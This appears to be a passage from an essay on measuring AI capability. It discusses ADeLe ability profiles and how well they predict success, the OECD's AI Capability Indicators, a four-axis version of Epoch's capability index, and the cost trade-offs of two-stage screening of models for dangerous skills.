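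In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team objects that factor analysis and Epoch's index depend on which models are in the data. If every model of a generation has some ability, that ability doesn't explain any differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. An ADeLe profile comes from one system's results and stays the same when other systems appear. Before ADeLe, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* had proposed separate measures of capability and generality for an individual system.

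This is an advantage, but the profiles of strong models depend on an assumption. The battery has few questions at level 5 and none rated higher, and OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of all the questions correctly. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. The levels have no upper limit in principle, but the current questions would distinguish poorly between the models of 2026. The steps between levels may also be unequal. On most of the knowledge scales, each level is a further stage of education, and the step from primary to middle school need not be the same size as the step from a degree to graduate study.

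### How well the demands predict success

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the predictor had not seen | AUROC |
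|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its performance declined faster on new ones. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues attribute much of their own method's decline to gaps in the data, since the 20 benchmarks don't contain every combination of demands.

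Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. AUROC doesn't measure the share of correct predictions, and GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

The results are good evidence that the demand ratings contain information about what makes questions hard for AI. They are weaker evidence for the ability profiles, which the predictor didn't use. All the benchmarks consisted of text questions, so the test doesn't show whether the ratings would predict success at a month of bookkeeping with real files and colleagues.

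ADeLe gives a profile of 18 abilities and no overall score, so somebody who rejects a single general capability could accept it. By Blackwell's theorem, she would lose nothing by having the profile instead of an average computed from it. But each ability is supposed to apply to every text task that requires it, so she would have to accept 18 fairly general quantities. A strict believer in the finite-test-set argument could object that nobody has a complete list of demands either. The AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks partly answers this objection, because it suggests that an incomplete list can still be useful.

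### The OECD's indicators

The OECD (2025) has also published scales of AI capability for policymakers, called the AI Capability Indicators. They cover nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and robotic intelligence. Each ability has a five-level scale leading up to full human equivalence. The OECD developed the indicators over five years, and 32 experts wrote the accompanying technical report.

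The OECD's ratings are expert judgements, while ADeLe's abilities are based on test results. The ADeLe Team considers its own method more robust but grants that the OECD's is simpler and may suit policymakers. Expert judgement also lets the OECD cover vision and robots, which ADeLe's text questions leave out. The levels are not equivalent, because an OECD level describes what systems can do "accurately and consistently", while a system with an ADeLe ability of 4 fails half the questions at level 4.

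The ratings are also old. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, before GPT-5 or any of the Claude 4 models existed, and calls the scales a beta version. They are useful for explaining to a minister that AI can be much further along in language than in handling objects, but too coarse to support a decision about invoices or a threshold for cyber attacks. Because there are nine separate ratings and no total, a critic could accept them as descriptions without believing in one general capability. She might still ask why the scales should progress towards human equivalence, when tasks that are easy for people are often hard for AI systems.

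### Four axes in place of one

Some researchers rebuilt Epoch's index with four axes in 2026 because of that mismatch. They wanted to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do very well on visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, so a single capability number can't rank people and those models correctly on both.

In the new version, the expected score of test-taker m on benchmark b is

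g_b + (1 − g_b) σ(Σ_k a_bk θ_mk − d_b).

Here θ_mk is the test-taker's ability on axis k, a_bk is how much the benchmark draws on that ability, d_b is the difficulty, g_b is the score from guessing, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but couldn't get a stable fit.

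Each axis is named after the benchmarks that best defined it: fluid intelligence (visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks, including the Remote Labor Index), and legacy question-answering. In this fit, the best models scored above every group of people on the science axis, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence.

Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one. However, the comparison included nine groups of people and the puzzles that put people and models in opposite orders, so one axis was bound to do badly. The result therefore doesn't show that four axes are needed to compare only AI models, though it does support Lewis's suspicion that a single index works partly because the models resemble one another.

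The data are also too sparse to determine the axes by themselves, because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the model produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, six of ten runs put the best models above the average person on fluid intelligence, and four put them below. The legacy axis may reflect the age of the tests more than any ability, because the leading models have no scores on the benchmarks that define it.

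Whether this version keeps a general quantity depends partly on how that term is defined. It drops the single number, but each axis still summarises many benchmarks, and models can improve on all four together. Someone who objects only to a single axis could accept it. The objection to the units that Lewis raises in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* would apply to each axis separately.

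### A cheap screen before an expensive test

Regulators already use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize, and a general score could serve the same purpose for models that have already been trained. In two-stage testing, every model takes a cheap, broad screening test, and only those that score above a cut-off go on to the expensive domain tests. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones to the domain tests.

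Suppose that of 1,000 models, the 100 best at some hazardous skill are dangerous. Assume also that the screen predicts this skill as well as the average of other benchmarks predicted Zhu's hidden benchmarks, that scores follow bell curves, and that the full test is always correct.

| Models tested in full | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
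| 100 | 66 | 34 | 34 |
| 200 | 88 | 12 | 112 |
| 300 | 96 | 4 | 204 |
| 400 | 99 | 1 | 301 |

Going from 200 full tests to 300 finds eight more dangerous models, or one for every 12 or 13 tests. The next hundred tests find only three. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as the chance that the next model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent, exceeds the cost of a test.

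If developers pay for the full tests, false alarms cost them money and delay their customers, while the harm from a miss falls on the victims of an attack. A developer who chooses the cut-off will therefore tend to set it too high. A regulator can set it instead, or make developers liable for the harm their untested models do. But a regulator that doesn't pay for the tests may set the cut-off too low, which would burden small developers most.

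The document firm bears both costs itself, so it can look for the cheapest balance between them. Suppose it uses a predictor to pick out summaries that are likely to be wrong and has staff write those by hand. Each error caught saves 72 dollars, and each good summary set aside wastes 8. Suppose the predictor has an AUROC of 0.75, the figure for ADeLe on new benchmarks, and its scores for good and wrong summaries follow bell curves with equal spread. To catch 90% of the errors, the firm would have to set aside about 63% of the good summaries, and its gain per document would fall to about 2.36 dollars, from 3.20 with no screen. If it caught only 46% of the errors, it would set aside about 15% of the good summaries and gain about 4.09 dollars per document.

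### What a screen should contain

I know of no study that has tried two-stage testing of this kind on AI models, but there is evidence about how to build the first stage. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the differences between models that persist across benchmarks from those specific to one benchmark. They used nearly 30,000 test runs on nine benchmarks for AI agents. For a fixed total number of tasks spread over k benchmarks, the reliability of the resulting ranking is roughly

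V / (V + B/k + E),

where V is the variance of the persistent differences, B is the variance of the benchmark-specific ones, and E is the remaining error. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. A broad screen should therefore take a few tasks from each of many benchmarks instead of many tasks from one.

Those two figures also imply that B is about as large as V. So for these agents, what is specific to a benchmark matters about as much as what carries over to others. A general screen can't measure the benchmark-specific part, so the second stage has to test the domain directly.

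The cut-off also needs care. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, warn that a small subset of tasks can rank software agents correctly and still give inaccurate scores. A regulator could use such a subset to pick the top fifth of models for full testing, but not to certify that a model is below a fixed level of danger.

The misses in the table come from random error, so a lower cut-off reduces them. But a cut-off low enough to catch a specialised model, such as one trained only on genetic sequences, would send nearly every other model for testing too. Specialised models need a separate trigger for testing, perhaps based on their training data.

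Two-stage testing uses a general score only to flag models for full testing. A critic could accept the score on the same terms as a compute threshold, provided someone also runs the full tests on a random sample of unflagged models to check how many dangerous ones it misses. If she would rather avoid a general score altogether, she could screen with ten short tests for ten named hazards and investigate any model that fails one. If each test gave a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, independently of the others, about 40% of harmless models would fail at least one. In practice the figure would be lower, because the same models would tend to fail several tests, which is the correlation between domains that she doubts.
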